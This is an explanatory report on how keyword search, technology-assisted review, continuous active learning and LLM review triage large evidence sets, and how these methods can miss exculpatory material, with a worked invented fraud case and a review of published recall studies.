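# AI triage of large evidence sets and the risk of missing exculpatory material

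## What is AI triage of evidence, and what could it miss?

AI triage of evidence is the use of software to decide which documents in a large collection a person will read, and in what order. Investigators, prosecutors and the parties to civil lawsuits use it. The usual form is technology-assisted review (TAR), in which people label some documents as relevant or not relevant, and the software learns from those labels to rank or classify the rest. In a newer form, LLM review, a large language model reads each document and classifies it according to written instructions. With both methods, people usually don't read the documents that the software ranks low or classifies as not relevant, and those documents may include a message that would help a defendant.

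Lawyers adopted these tools because of the volume of documents. The average case at the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes the most serious frauds in England and Wales, has around 5 million documents, and its largest has 48 million. Those figures come from the Home Office's *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025), an independent review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher KC. At one document a minute, 37 hours a week and 47 weeks a year, one person would need about 48 years to read the average case. Reading everything is not realistic, so the fair comparison is between ranking software and cruder ways of choosing what to read, such as keywords and date ranges.

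### What the prosecution has to hand over

In the United States, the basic disclosure rule comes from *Brady v. Maryland*. A Maryland court convicted John Brady of murder and sentenced him to death after prosecutors had hidden another man's confession, and in 1963 the Supreme Court held that this violated his right to due process. *AI Suppression* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rule, as later cases have shaped it, as a duty to disclose all material exculpatory or impeachment evidence that prosecutors lawfully possess. Impeachment evidence damages a prosecution witness's credibility. Evidence is "material", roughly, if there is a reasonable probability that the trial would have ended differently if the defence had had it. A prosecutor can break the rule by oversight, without bad faith. Courts have not settled whether the rule covers a document that nobody on the prosecution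 side has ever seen.

In England and Wales, prosecutors normally hold a good deal of relevant material that they do not rely on at trial, which lawyers call unused material. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, they must disclose an item if it "might reasonably be considered capable of" helping the defence or weakening the case against the defendant. In the Home Office review, Fisher explains that "might" and "capable of" widen the test, because an item qualifies on the effect it could have, while "reasonably" narrows it, because the prosecutor needs objective grounds. The wording does not require the item to be likely to change the verdict, so the English test as written covers more material than Brady does.

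An invented case shows what both rules are after. Police suspect Dana, a manager, of approving false invoices, and they seize her phone and her employer's mail server. Three of the messages they now hold would help her:

- An alibi. At the minute when someone used Dana's account to approve the largest invoice, she was texting her brother from a school play about a child's costume.
- A sign of another person's guilt. A month earlier, a colleague had emailed the IT desk to ask for Dana's password "while she's away".
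- A witness's inconsistent statement. The finance director has told police that he never saw the invoices. In an old email to a supplier he wrote that he had checked them himself.

All three meet the English test. Under Brady, the first two are exculpatory and the third is impeachment evidence. A court would still ask whether each was material, which depends on how strong the rest of the case against Dana was.

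### From the seizure to the defence

Those messages have a long way to travel before Dana's lawyer sees them, and they can drop out at any point.

Officers first collect material, and they can search only what they have collected. English law discourages them from taking everything. In *R v Bater-James* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that there is no presumption that police should inspect or download a complainant's or witness's phone. If the finance director emailed the supplier from his own phone, officers may never collect the email.

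A forensic unit then extracts the data, and processing software unpacks it, pulls out any text and builds an index. Later readers can't notice a failure at this stage because they never see the missing item. In November 2025, the SFO discovered that one of its older systems had mishandled some container files (files that hold other files, such as zipped folders). As a result, some items may never have been available for review in about 20 cases, according to the Law Gazette. The SFO has since resolved one of those cases and found no sign that anyone had missed material evidence.

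Next, investigators often narrow the collection with search terms. Somebody has to think of the right words, and a search for supplier names and invoice numbers will not return a text about a costume. The results also depend on whether the search is set to find only the exact word or to include words with the same stem or a similar meaning. A defence lawyer writing in the Law Gazette described an SFO system in which a search for "bribe" did not return the sentence "I have paid a bribe." because the search term did not include the full stop.

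The software then ranks the files that are left. In the process the Home Office review describes, an officer labels a first batch, and the software infers which features are associated with relevance and lists the rest from most to least likely to be relevant. It updates the ranking using the officer's later decisions. If the early labels all concern invoices, the email about Dana's password may be ranked far down the list.

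People then read down the list until they satisfy a stopping rule, the review team's test for when it may stop. Someone who reads a document may still miss why it matters. Investigators told Fisher that two disclosure officers can look at the same material and reach entirely different conclusions about whether to disclose it. An officer who has not heard that Dana was at a school play has no particular reason to pause over the costume.

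In England, relevant unused items go onto a schedule, which describes them for the prosecutor and the defence. Inspectors who examined 146 Crown Court cases in 2017 found almost a quarter of the schedules "wholly inadequate". A text listed as "family messages" would be easy to overlook. At the last stage, the defence can also miss evidence. *Defense Use of Digital Discovery in Criminal Cases*, a study of felony cases in four Texas counties between 2018 and 2020, found that a substantial number of defence lawyers never opened the evidence prosecutors had disclosed to them.

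Most of these losses have nothing to do with machine learning. Ranking adds one more filter to several older ones, though it often determines the outcome for more documents than any other filter.

### How to measure what a review missed

Suppose the collection in Dana's case contains 1,000,000 documents. Of these, 10,000 are relevant, and 20 of the relevant ones are exculpatory, including her three messages. (Exculpatory here means anything that helps the defence, including material that undermines a witness.) The software ranks the whole collection. People read the top 100,000 documents and find 9,000 relevant ones. That leaves 900,000 documents in the unread set, of which 1,000 are relevant. Four measures describe the result.

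| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of the collection that consists of documents of the kind sought | 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Recall | Share of all the documents sought that the review found | 9,000 ÷ 10,000 | 90% |
| Precision | Share of the documents selected by the review that were in fact sought | 9,000 ÷ 100,000 | 9% |
| Elusion | Share of the unread set that consists of documents that the review should have found | 1,000 ÷ 900,000 | about 0.11% |

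The low precision means only that people read 91,000 documents they did not need, which costs money but does Dana no harm. The software still helped, because its ranked list of 100,000 documents contained 9,000 relevant ones, while a random selection of the same size would have contained about 1,000.

Elusion is the figure most likely to mislead. Here, a rate of 0.11% means that a thousand relevant documents were missed. The rate was bound to be small because relevant documents were rare. If the team had chosen its 100,000 documents at random and missed nine-tenths of the relevant material, elusion would still have been only 1%.

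Only one in every 50,000 documents is exculpatory, 20 in total, and none of the four figures shows where those 20 are. If the misses were spread evenly, about two of them would be in the unread set, but recall would still be 90% even if all 20 were in it. Recall also covers only documents that reached the ranking stage, so an email on a phone that police never seized, or in a file that failed to unpack, does not count as a miss.

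### Why a miss costs more in a criminal case

These tools and measures developed in civil litigation, where a US federal court first expressly endorsed TAR in 2012. A company that receives 90% of the relevant emails in a contract dispute can usually work out what happened, because business documents repeat one another, and it mostly risks losing money. Dana risks losing her liberty, and the text to her brother may have no duplicate among the other 9,999 relevant documents.

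Hartline and colleagues explain that civil litigants sometimes validate their review by giving the other side a small set of documents that the software labelled negative. Prosecutors may not be able to do the same, because in a federal case some of those documents may be earlier statements by prosecution witnesses. US law lets the government withhold such statements until the witness has testified, though it must disclose any Brady material in them sooner. So a prosecutor may have good reason not to show the defence the rejected documents in the cases where sorting them correctly matters most.

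When triage misses an exculpatory document, neither the prosecution nor the defence knows it exists. If the government seized the only copy, even a diligent defence investigation will not find it. An undiscovered omission leads to no appeal or ruling and is not counted in any statistics. Hartline and colleagues cite a study by Jennifer Mason McAward of 386 state and federal Brady rulings between 2004 and 2022, which found that 42% of the violations were unintentional. This is decent evidence that honest oversight is a common cause of the failures that come to light, but it does not show how many go undiscovered. A short list of known failures would therefore be weak evidence that failures are rare.

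The consequences vary when missed evidence is later discovered. Lisa McKinnon-Lower, a partner at the law firm Spencer West, warns that if AI-assisted disclosure in England overlooks material that could assist the defence, there could be grounds for an appeal or for dismissal of the case. Relief is harder for defendants to get in the United States. According to Hartline and colleagues, most convictions there survive even after an appellate court has found Brady misconduct, because the burden for overturning them is so high.

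### Who uses these tools now

The US Department of Justice has offered its lawyers document-ranking software for years. The department's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the DOJ RelativityOne* (2021) describes a cloud system for searching, analysing and producing large amounts of data. Its "active learning" feature uses reviewers' actions to find more documents of the kind they seem to want. The department planned to make the system available to all its litigating components. The US Department of Justice's *Privacy Impact Assessment for USA Relativity* (2022) describes a separate Relativity system for US Attorneys' Offices, which bring most federal prosecutions. These documents show that prosecutors have the tools, but not how often they use the ranking in criminal cases or what recall it achieves. Hartline and colleagues write that prosecutors regularly rely on technology-assisted review (TAR),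 but they found no mention of it in the department's manual for prosecutors.

In *Serious Fraud Office*, a written answer to Parliament, the then Solicitor General, Rigby (2025), disclosed that Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) had tried technology-assisted review (TAR) on a live criminal case. Rigby called the test a success and said TAR could help the SFO meet its disclosure obligations more efficiently. Rigby also said that officials still decided what was relevant and what to disclose, and that the SFO would use TAR on more cases, but gave no figure for what the ranking had missed. The SFO promises further investment in TAR and AI in its 2026–27 business plan, according to the New Law Journal's *Technology push to assist in capture of fraudsters & fakers* (2026).

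The rules on disclosure are changing to reflect existing practice. In July 2026 the government accepted 35 of Fisher's 45 recommendations, including legislation to allow AI in disclosure, according to Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026). The law firm Peters & Peters notes that the official code of practice had not previously addressed whether technology could replace line-by-line reading by a person. The amended code will confirm that officers and prosecutors may be "aided by technology" when looking for relevant and disclosable material.

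Local prosecutors in the United States have also started using AI to review evidence, often beginning with video. In KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*, published in October 2026, Sim Gill, the district attorney of Salt Lake County, Utah, gave the example of a 45-minute call attended by five officers, each wearing a camera, which leaves prosecutors with nearly four hours of footage. Software makes searchable transcripts and points attorneys to moments that may matter, and Gill then goes to "put eyes on that myself". His check is a sensible safeguard against false alarms, but it can't catch a remark in footage the software did not flag, because nobody watches that footage.

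The same difficulty affects the most direct evidence of how practitioners see these tools. Jenia Iontcheva Turner, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, surveyed prosecutors and defence attorneys about their use of AI. The responses, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026), suggest that they use it cautiously, for tasks where they think the risk is low or where human review can keep it low. Turner attributes this caution to an awareness that a prosecutor who uncritically trusts AI to find exculpatory evidence may contribute to a wrongful conviction, and that a defence lawyer who defers to it may be giving constitutionally ineffective assistance. The survey measures perceived risk, which may differ from the actual risk. A lawyer can correct a bad summary by opening the original, but to catch an error in a ranked list, the lawyer would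 have to open documents that the ranking gave no reason to open.

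## How do review tools choose what a person reads?

Review tools commonly use four methods: keyword search, a classifier that people train once, continuous active learning (CAL) and LLM review. Each needs something different from the user and leaves different documents unread. Investigators often combine them on the same case.

### Keyword search

In a keyword search, the user supplies words, usually joined by AND or OR. The software looks them up in an index and returns every document that fits the query, without estimating how relevant each one is. Nobody reads the documents that don't match.

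A keyword search with more terms does not necessarily find more of the relevant documents. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) measured the share of relevant documents that keyword queries matched in four real legal matters. A nine-term query matched 95% in one matter, while a 46-term query matched only 26% in another.

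Sometimes a team notices the gap. Relativity, which makes the review software that the US Department of Justice uses, quotes a practitioner whose team saw on a chart that the share of relevant hits fell sharply in 2018. The team sampled documents from that period and found that it should have searched for a particular project's name. A gap affecting a single message, such as Dana's text about a costume, would not show up on a chart.

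### A classifier trained once

Some review tools select documents using labelled examples instead of search terms. Reviewers label a training set, often a few thousand documents, as relevant or not relevant. The software fits a classifier, a formula that separates the two groups, and uses it to score the rest of the collection. People then read the documents that score above a cut-off and leave the others unread.

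Review tools commonly use a linear classifier. Each document can be pictured as a dot on a sheet of graph paper. The dot is further right if the document contains more words about invoices, and further up if it contains more words about office routine, such as lunch and parking. The examples labelled relevant gather at the bottom right and those labelled irrelevant at the top left. The software finds the straight line that best separates the two groups, then places every unlabelled document on the same sheet. A document's score is its distance from the line, positive on the relevant side and negative on the other.

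Real tools do this with thousands of directions instead of two, roughly one for each word. Relativity's *Review Center* describes a product that converts a document's distance from the boundary into a rank from 0 to 100, with documents close to the boundary ranked near 50.

Dana's text about the costume has no invoice or office words, so its dot sits in the bottom left corner. Most of a large collection is irrelevant, and many irrelevant documents also lack invoice words, so that corner usually falls on the negative side of the line. The low score reflects only how little the text has in common with the relevant examples.

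The training set can be a random sample, or the software can select the documents it is least certain about for labeling. Either way, someone has to decide when the classifier has learned enough. Microsoft's *Learn about predictive coding in eDiscovery (Premium) (preview)* described a model as stable once a new round of labels changed the scores of fewer than 5% of the items. Stable scores can still be wrong if the training set contained no example of some kind of relevant document.

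In an example from Cormack and Grossman, a collection contains 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets, and on average one of them would be relevant. More than a third of such training sets would contain no relevant spreadsheets. A classifier trained on one of those could learn to score spreadsheets low in general, and the review would then miss a thousand relevant ones.

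### Continuous active learning

CAL merges training with reading. The classifier never becomes final, because the software refits it as the review goes on. In the version that Hartline and colleagues set out, the steps are:

1. Choose a first batch of documents, at random or with a keyword search.
2. Have a person read each document and label it positive (of the kind sought) or negative.
3. Fit a classifier to all the labels so far.
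4. Score the unread documents and rank them from highest to lowest.
5. Have a person read and label the top batch.
6. Go back to step 3, and repeat until new batches yield almost nothing positive.

Whatever remains in the ranking at that point is the unread set.

This example of a round uses ten short documents from Dana's case. A reviewer has already labelled "Approve supplier invoice today" and "Supplier invoice overdue, approve payment" as relevant, and "Canteen lunch menu today" and "Car park closed Friday" as not relevant.

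Real tools fit the classifier by solving an optimisation problem, but this example uses a simpler rule. A word's weight is the number of relevant documents that contain it minus the number of irrelevant ones. "Invoice", "supplier" and "approve" get +2 each, and "overdue" and "payment" get +1. "Today" gets 0 because it occurs in one relevant and one irrelevant document. The other words in the two irrelevant documents get −1 each, and words that appear in no labelled document get 0. A document's score is the sum of its words' weights. The example counts "invoices" as "invoice" and ignores small words such as "your".

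| Unread document | Words with a weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve second supplier invoice" | approve +2, supplier +2, invoice +2 | 6 |
| "I checked your invoices myself" | invoice +2 | 2 |
| "Salary payment on Monday" | payment +1 | 1 |
| "Library book overdue" | overdue +1 | 1 |
| "Need Dana's password while she's away" | none | 0 |
| "Costume ripped, is the spare in your car?" | car −1 | −1 |

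With a batch size of two, the reviewer reads the top two documents and labels both relevant. One is the finance director's email, which contradicts what he told police, so the reviewer has already found something that helps Dana. The software then refits the classifier. The weight of "invoice" rises to 4, but the scores of the four remaining documents stay the same because they share no words with the newly labelled ones.

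The next batch contains the salary notice and the library reminder, neither of which is relevant. A team that stops after a batch with nothing relevant would stop here, without reading the password request and the alibi, which would have made up the following batch.

The alibi ranked last because nobody had labelled a document about costumes and because "car" had appeared in a notice about parking. Neither fact bears on who approved the invoice. In a real collection, hundreds of thousands of documents may share a word or two with the relevant examples, and all of them would rank above the alibi.

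Some evidence suggests that CAL copes with variety better than this toy example implies. As reviewers run out of easy documents, their new labels pull the classifier towards harder ones, and Cormack and Grossman find it hard to imagine how an early bias could survive that process. *QuOTeS* (2023), a paper on summarising technical literature, reports simulations in which CAL reached high recall for each facet of a topic as well as for the topic overall. But the simulated reviewer was looking for all of those facets, and an investigator may not be looking for an alibi.

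#### Why CAL displaced one-off training

Much of the case for CAL comes from an experiment Cormack and Grossman published in 2014. They simulated eight reviews, on collections of between about 290,000 and 1.1 million documents. In place of a human reviewer, a program supplied labels from earlier reviews, including their mistakes. Cormack and Grossman counted how many documents a person would have had to read, for training and review together, to reach 75% recall.

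In a search for documents about a type of commodity deal, CAL needed about 6,000 documents. A classifier trained on random examples needed 56,000, even when the researchers used hindsight to pick the best size for the training set. Asking for labels on the most uncertain documents brought the total to 7,000 if training stopped after 5,000 labels, but 237,000 if it stopped after 2,000. A real team would not have known whether it was stopping at the better or worse of those two points. CAL needed the fewest documents, or tied for the fewest, in all eight reviews.

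The simulation was easier than a real review in one respect, because the program always gave the same document the same label. Cormack had also helped develop the method that performed best. Still, most of that method's margins over random training were too large for either point to explain.

Later versions need less from the user at the start. In *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) began with a single relevant document, which could be just a written description of the topic. The software temporarily treated 100 random documents as irrelevant to give the classifier something to compare it with. The first batch for review contained one document, and each later batch was about a tenth larger than the one before. On a few topics the software found hardly anything beyond the starting document, but they thought a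 user would easily notice this failure.

CAL requires people to read every document it finds. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) also tested a variant called S-CAL on 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry. Reviewers labeled a sample of 2,000 documents to train the classifier, which then scored the collection. Once the software had converted the documents into numbers, training and scoring took eight seconds on ordinary hardware. S-CAL reduces the amount of reading because the classifier sorts documents that nobody reads, including those it selects.

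### LLM review

In LLM review, the user gives the model written instructions. Senior lawyers have long written protocols that tell junior reviewers what to look for. *Beyond the Bar* (2024), the first study of LLM review in a live legal matter, used such a protocol as the prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.

*Developing prompt criteria* (2026), Relativity's guide to instructing its AI review tool, tells users to summarise the case, list unusual aliases and code names, and describe in five to ten sentences what makes a document relevant. The instructions can't exceed 15,000 characters in total. The guide advises against pasting in the formal request for documents, which is often too long and complex to give good results, so the model applies somebody's paraphrase of the request instead.

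The model then judges each document separately. According to Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* (2026), the output includes:

- a score from 0 to 4, where 2 means borderline and 4 highly relevant;
- a written reason for the score;
- a counter-argument, with assumptions or further facts that could reverse it;
- up to five quotations from the document.

The software checks that the quotations occur in the text. If it can't find one, it replaces the score with −1 to mark an error. This helps guard against invented evidence, but documents that the model rates as irrelevant usually come with no quotation to check.

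Unlike a classifier, an LLM doesn't need a similar labelled example. If it is told to look for any sign that someone else had access to Dana's account, it has a good chance of recognising the request for her password. The costume text is harder to recognise because the model reads one document at a time. It can't connect the text with the invoice approval unless it is told when the approval happened and asked to look for evidence of where Dana was.

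#### Tuning the instructions

Users improve the instructions by trial and error. Relativity recommends running them on 50 test documents, some relevant and some not, and comparing the results with labels from people. Where the two disagree, the user looks for a reason, such as an undefined acronym, and rewrites the instructions. Once the two agree reasonably well, the user tries another 50 documents, makes further changes if necessary, and then runs the instructions on the larger set.

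Samples of this size can expose a badly worded description of the main subject, but they are much less likely to show how the instructions treat something rare. In the collection of a million documents from Dana's case, 20 of the 10,000 relevant documents were exculpatory. Even if all 100 test documents were relevant ones chosen at random, the chance that any of them was exculpatory would be only about 18%. To test how the instructions treat such documents, a team would have to include examples it had written or already knew about.

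#### What happens to the scores

Relativity's *Using aiR for Review with Review Center* (2026) gives the example of sending every document with a score of 2, 3 or 4 to a queue for human review. Under that rule, documents with a score of 0 or 1 go unread. Documents marked −1, which include files with too much or too little text, also go unread unless someone handles them separately. The model receives only the extracted text, so it could not assess a photograph of Dana at the play.

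Lawyers disagree about how much of the review work LLMs should take over. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) predicted that LLMs would not largely replace traditional relevance review that year but would become integral to related tasks, such as screening for legally privileged documents. In *AI and the evolution of document review and production*, McQuillen and McCann (2026) favour combining CAL with generative AI under human oversight, partly because courts have already endorsed CAL. Hartline and colleagues likewise describe the generative features of review software as a supplement to CAL.

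Some newer systems let an LLM agent search in several steps, basing each query on earlier results. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) warns that one early misclassification can then affect hundreds of later decisions without anyone noticing.

A review can also leave people out after the tuning stage. The law firm Redgrave did this in the LLM half of the case study that Cormack and Grossman reanalysed in 2026, treating the model's selection as final. English criminal practice may move the same way. In *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm*, Eddison-Cook (2026) reads the government's July 2026 response as the first official approval for prosecutors to identify relevant and disclosable material without human review.

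### The choices a user controls

Two teams using the same software on the same documents can end up with different documents unread, because the software leaves several decisions to the user.

The first batch of documents matters a great deal when a classifier learns only once. It usually matters less with CAL. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), a US ruling that Grossman and Cormack quote on their website, Judge Andrew Peck called the batch's contents "much less significant" under that method. But in one of the 2014 simulations, a random first batch of 1,000 documents contained only two relevant ones, and the number of documents that had to be read to reach 75% recall rose from 6,000 to 637,000. Choosing the first batch by keyword search avoided the problem. Another precaution, described in Relativity's *Creating a Review Center queue* (2026), is to mix in random documents, which can make up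 as much as 20% of what reviewers see and help keep the classifier from settling on a narrow subject.

The same guide recommends leaving images, maps, compressed files and mostly numerical spreadsheets out of the ranked queue. Images and spreadsheets can have their own queues, but somebody has to set them up.

In Relativity's product, the user picks one label as positive and one as negative, and the software treats any others as neutral. Suppose reviewers can mark a document "relevant", "not relevant" or "may help the defence". If "relevant" is the positive label, a document marked "may help the defence" does not count as a positive example, so finding one does not prompt the software to look for more like it.

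Relativity's classifier predicts that a document is relevant if it ranks 50 or above, unless the user changes that cut-off. LLM scores are coarser. In the Redgrave data, Cormack and Grossman found only two workable cut-offs for the LLM and no principled way to choose between them, whereas a ranked list can be cut off at any point. LLM scores can also change when the user reruns the same instructions. Relativity says the change is usually small, such as from 1 to 2, but if people read only documents that score 2 or more, that change determines whether anyone reads the document.

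Redgrave has kept the wording of its instructions confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of its result came from the model and how much from the person who wrote the instructions.

The simplest stopping rule ends the review after a set number of irrelevant documents in a row. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a tool for screening medical studies that offers this rule and a statistical one, which tests whether the review has reached a target such as 99% recall. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes weighing the burden of reading more documents against the value of what they might contain, and tests the idea on patent searches and systematic reviews. To use that rule in Dana's case, someone would have to decide how much more reading is justified to find an undiscovered alibi.

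## How much relevant material do these reviews miss?

Published tests of TAR and LLM review, excluding vendors' announcements, mostly report recall between about 60% and 90%, so it is not unusual for a review to miss one relevant document in five. People who read every document often do no better, partly because they disagree about which documents are relevant.

### Keyword search in 1985

The best-known early test, Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), showed how wrong lawyers can be about their own searches. It used just under 40,000 documents from the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into keyword queries. The paralegals revised each query until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of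 the relevant documents, the minimum the lawyers had said they needed.

Blair and Maron then sampled the documents that the searches had not returned, concentrating on the groups most likely to contain relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests measured, the searches found an average of 20% of the relevant documents, with a range of 3% to 79%. These figures are upper limits, because relevant documents outside the sampled groups did not count as misses.

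Average precision was 79%, so most of what the lawyers saw was relevant, and nothing they saw showed that other relevant documents were missing. When lawyers ran the searches themselves on five requests, they averaged 15% recall, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference small enough to be chance. Gerard Salton, a researcher in the field, objected that broader queries would have found more relevant documents, along with more irrelevant ones. That may be true, but the lawyers had no reason to ask for broader queries because they thought they had finished.

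### People reading the same documents

Reading every document would avoid having to choose search terms, but reviewers often disagree about which documents are relevant. Researchers measure agreement between two reviewers by overlap, which is the number of documents both marked relevant divided by the number at least one marked relevant. If one reviewer marks ten emails, another marks eight, and six are on both lists, the overlap is 6 out of 12, or 50%.

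In 2010, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot published a study of documents that lawyers had given the US Department of Justice during its inquiry into the merger of Verizon and MCI. Two new teams of professional reviewers each read the same random sample of 5,000 documents. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, calculated from the results that the new teams had an overlap of 28% with each other and that each had an overlap of about 16% with the original review.

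With so little agreement, a team's recall depends heavily on whose decisions count as correct. A senior lawyer settled the 1,487 documents on which the new teams disagreed. The teams' recall was 77% and 84% when measured against the resulting labels, but the same decisions gave 49% and 53% when measured against the original review. The higher figures are also generous, because the senior lawyer never looked at documents that both teams had rejected, so any relevant documents among them did not count as misses.

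The same study included two software-assisted reviews. Measured against the original review, they had recall of 46% and 53%, about the same as the human teams, and somewhat better precision. Grossman and Cormack considered this inconclusive, because the scores had changed far more when the reference labels changed than when software replaced people.

Experts disagree about relevance too. Ellen Voorhees, who studies how to evaluate search systems, found that the judgments of professional information-retrieval experts overlapped by 42% to 49%. She concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit for a search system, because people agree with each other only to about that level. Reviewers also don't always agree with their own earlier judgments. Cormack and Grossman list three tests in which a state archivist judged the same documents twice, and the two sets of judgments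 overlapped by 60%, 64% and 81%.

### The case for software, from 2009

The most influential evidence that TAR can beat reading every document comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual research exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2009 the organisers gave teams 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, along with an invented legal complaint and seven requests for documents, including one about a type of commodity deal and another about fantasy football.

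Grossman and Cormack analysed five reviews, one by the legal search firm H5 and four by the University of Waterloo. In each, people read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection. Recall averaged 77% and ranged from 67% to 87%, while precision averaged 85%. They concluded that the organisers' own reviewers, who were law students and professional document reviewers, would have done worse than this if they had read the whole collection. Nobody had read it all, so Grossman and Cormack estimated how those reviewers would have done from their labels on samples of about 7,000 documents per request.

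The reference labels may have helped the software teams. They began as the reviewers' own labels, and a team could appeal any label to a senior lawyer, whose decision was final. A reviewer's mistake stood unless a team appealed, and the teams had most reason to appeal the mistakes that hurt their scores. Cormack also took part in the Waterloo reviews, so he helped evaluate his own method. The two teams were specialists, so their results show what skilled users can achieve rather than what a typical police force or law firm would get.

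People still did much of the work in the experiment, and at Waterloo a person checked every document before the team submitted it. The experiment is good evidence that people who use software to choose what they read can do better than people who read everything, but it did not test software working alone.

### The Redgrave dispute

LLMs make review by software alone a realistic option. Redgrave's case study, published in June 2026, compared Relativity's LLM tool with a team of contract reviewers using the company's older active-learning tool. *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website by Keeling, one of the study's co-authors, reports 88% recall for the LLM and 64% for the team.

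Both reviews covered the same 45,004 documents from the public opioid archive. To be relevant, a document had to do more than mention drug marketing; it had to contain evidence that a company had complied with federal marketing rules, broken them or recklessly disregarded them.

*Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks* (Robinson, 2026) describes the study's two reviews. For the LLM review, a Redgrave lawyer spent about 18 hours trying 43 versions of the instructions, then ran the final version once. For the other review, the older tool ranked the collection and 24 contract reviewers read the top 34,409 documents, which took about 1,123 hours. The study's expert, another Redgrave lawyer, then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either review's results and marked 73 relevant. The LLM had selected 64 of those 73, and the contract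 reviewers had selected 47.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for the luck of the sample, runs from 78% to 94% for the LLM and from 52% to 75% for the team. But Cormack and Grossman argue that the two figures measure different things. A document counted as found by the LLM as soon as the model selected it, whereas a document that the older tool ranked highly counted only if a contract reviewer also marked it relevant. They recalculated recall with the same final decision-maker on both sides:

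| Who makes the final decision | Recall with the LLM tool | Recall with the older ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| The software | 88% | 97% |
| The contract reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |

The older tool put about 71 of the 73 relevant documents in front of readers, who rejected 24 of them. The other two of the team's 26 misses were ranked below the cut-off. The tool's 97% came from a reading list containing three-quarters of the collection, so it doesn't make the tool a better classifier. By the expert's standard, only about 9% of that list was relevant. Cormack and Grossman accept that using the tool without human filtering would probably cost too much.

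Redgrave had already stated that the 64% was "not a property of the algorithm in isolation", so the two sides largely agree about what the figure measures. They disagree about whether it shows that generative AI outperforms TAR. A client choosing between these two complete services would have received more relevant documents from the LLM service, but the result is much weaker evidence about which software identifies relevant documents better.

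#### Who was right about the rejected documents?

The contract reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers considered relevant. Their overlap was 32%, which is typical of earlier studies. Cormack and Grossman suggest that the scores may partly reflect how closely each side's idea of relevance matched the expert's. The expert and the lawyer who wrote the LLM's instructions worked at the same firm and co-wrote the study, so they may have shared an understanding of the relevance rule that the outside reviewers lacked. The published results can't separate that advantage from better reading by the LLM.

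When Redgrave showed the expert the LLM's reasons for selecting 151 documents that he had rejected, the expert reclassified ten as relevant. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert's first reading had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Nobody tested whether similar arguments would have led him to reject any of the 73 documents he had originally marked relevant, and no second expert checked whether he was right to reclassify the ten.

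Because the LLM had selected all ten, this check could only improve its score. Adding them raises its recall to 74 out of 83, or 89%. The contract team's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had marked relevant.

#### A cheaper classifier on the same documents

Cormack and Grossman trained S-CAL, a variant of CAL, on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' labels. It roughly matched the LLM at both of the LLM's usable cut-offs and could exceed 90% recall by selecting more documents. Its selections had a 36% overlap with the expert's, slightly higher than the contract reviewers' 32%, probably because the classifier learned the reviewers' general pattern without copying every mistake.

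S-CAL would probably have needed more human time than the LLM. At the contract team's pace of about 31 documents an hour, labelling 2,000 documents would take about 65 hours, compared with 18 hours for writing the LLM's instructions. The full cost is harder to compare, because Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much LLM processing its subscription includes or what it charges for more.

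### Other tests of LLMs

*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling (of Redgrave), Mangum and colleagues, compared Relativity's LLM tool with human reviewers' decisions on 1,600 documents from a real legal matter. It reports 89% recall and 85% precision for relevance, though the results varied with the type of document. The tool was less consistent at sorting documents by issue, where accuracy often depended on the nuances of the issue. This matters for criminal cases because deciding whether a document helps the defence is more like sorting by issue than judging general relevance.

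Vendors have announced higher figures. Syllo, which sells an LLM agent for document review, reported average estimated recall of 97.8% and precision of 79.7% over its last ten completed relevance reviews. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues) quotes a 2025 magazine article's statement that early studies suggested generative AI could find over 95% of relevant documents. Such results are possible on an easy enough task, but Redgrave's 88% is more informative, despite the dispute, because it came from a public collection that other researchers could reanalyse.

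*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) tested newer models outside law. It compared how well people and models chose which of 1,131 records belonged in a scoping review, a survey of the published work on a topic. Of those records, 316 were eligible. Two human workflows and two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each found between 82% and 83% of the eligible records, while keeping less than half of all records for further reading. Google's Gemini 3.1 found 84% of the eligible records but kept 57% of all records.

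How the researchers supplied the records mattered as much as which model they used. GPT-5.4's recall fell from 83% to 67% when they gave it all the records at once instead of in batches of files. Selecting more records also did not guarantee higher recall. The older Gemini 3 kept 63% of the records, more than any other workflow, but found only 77% of the eligible ones.

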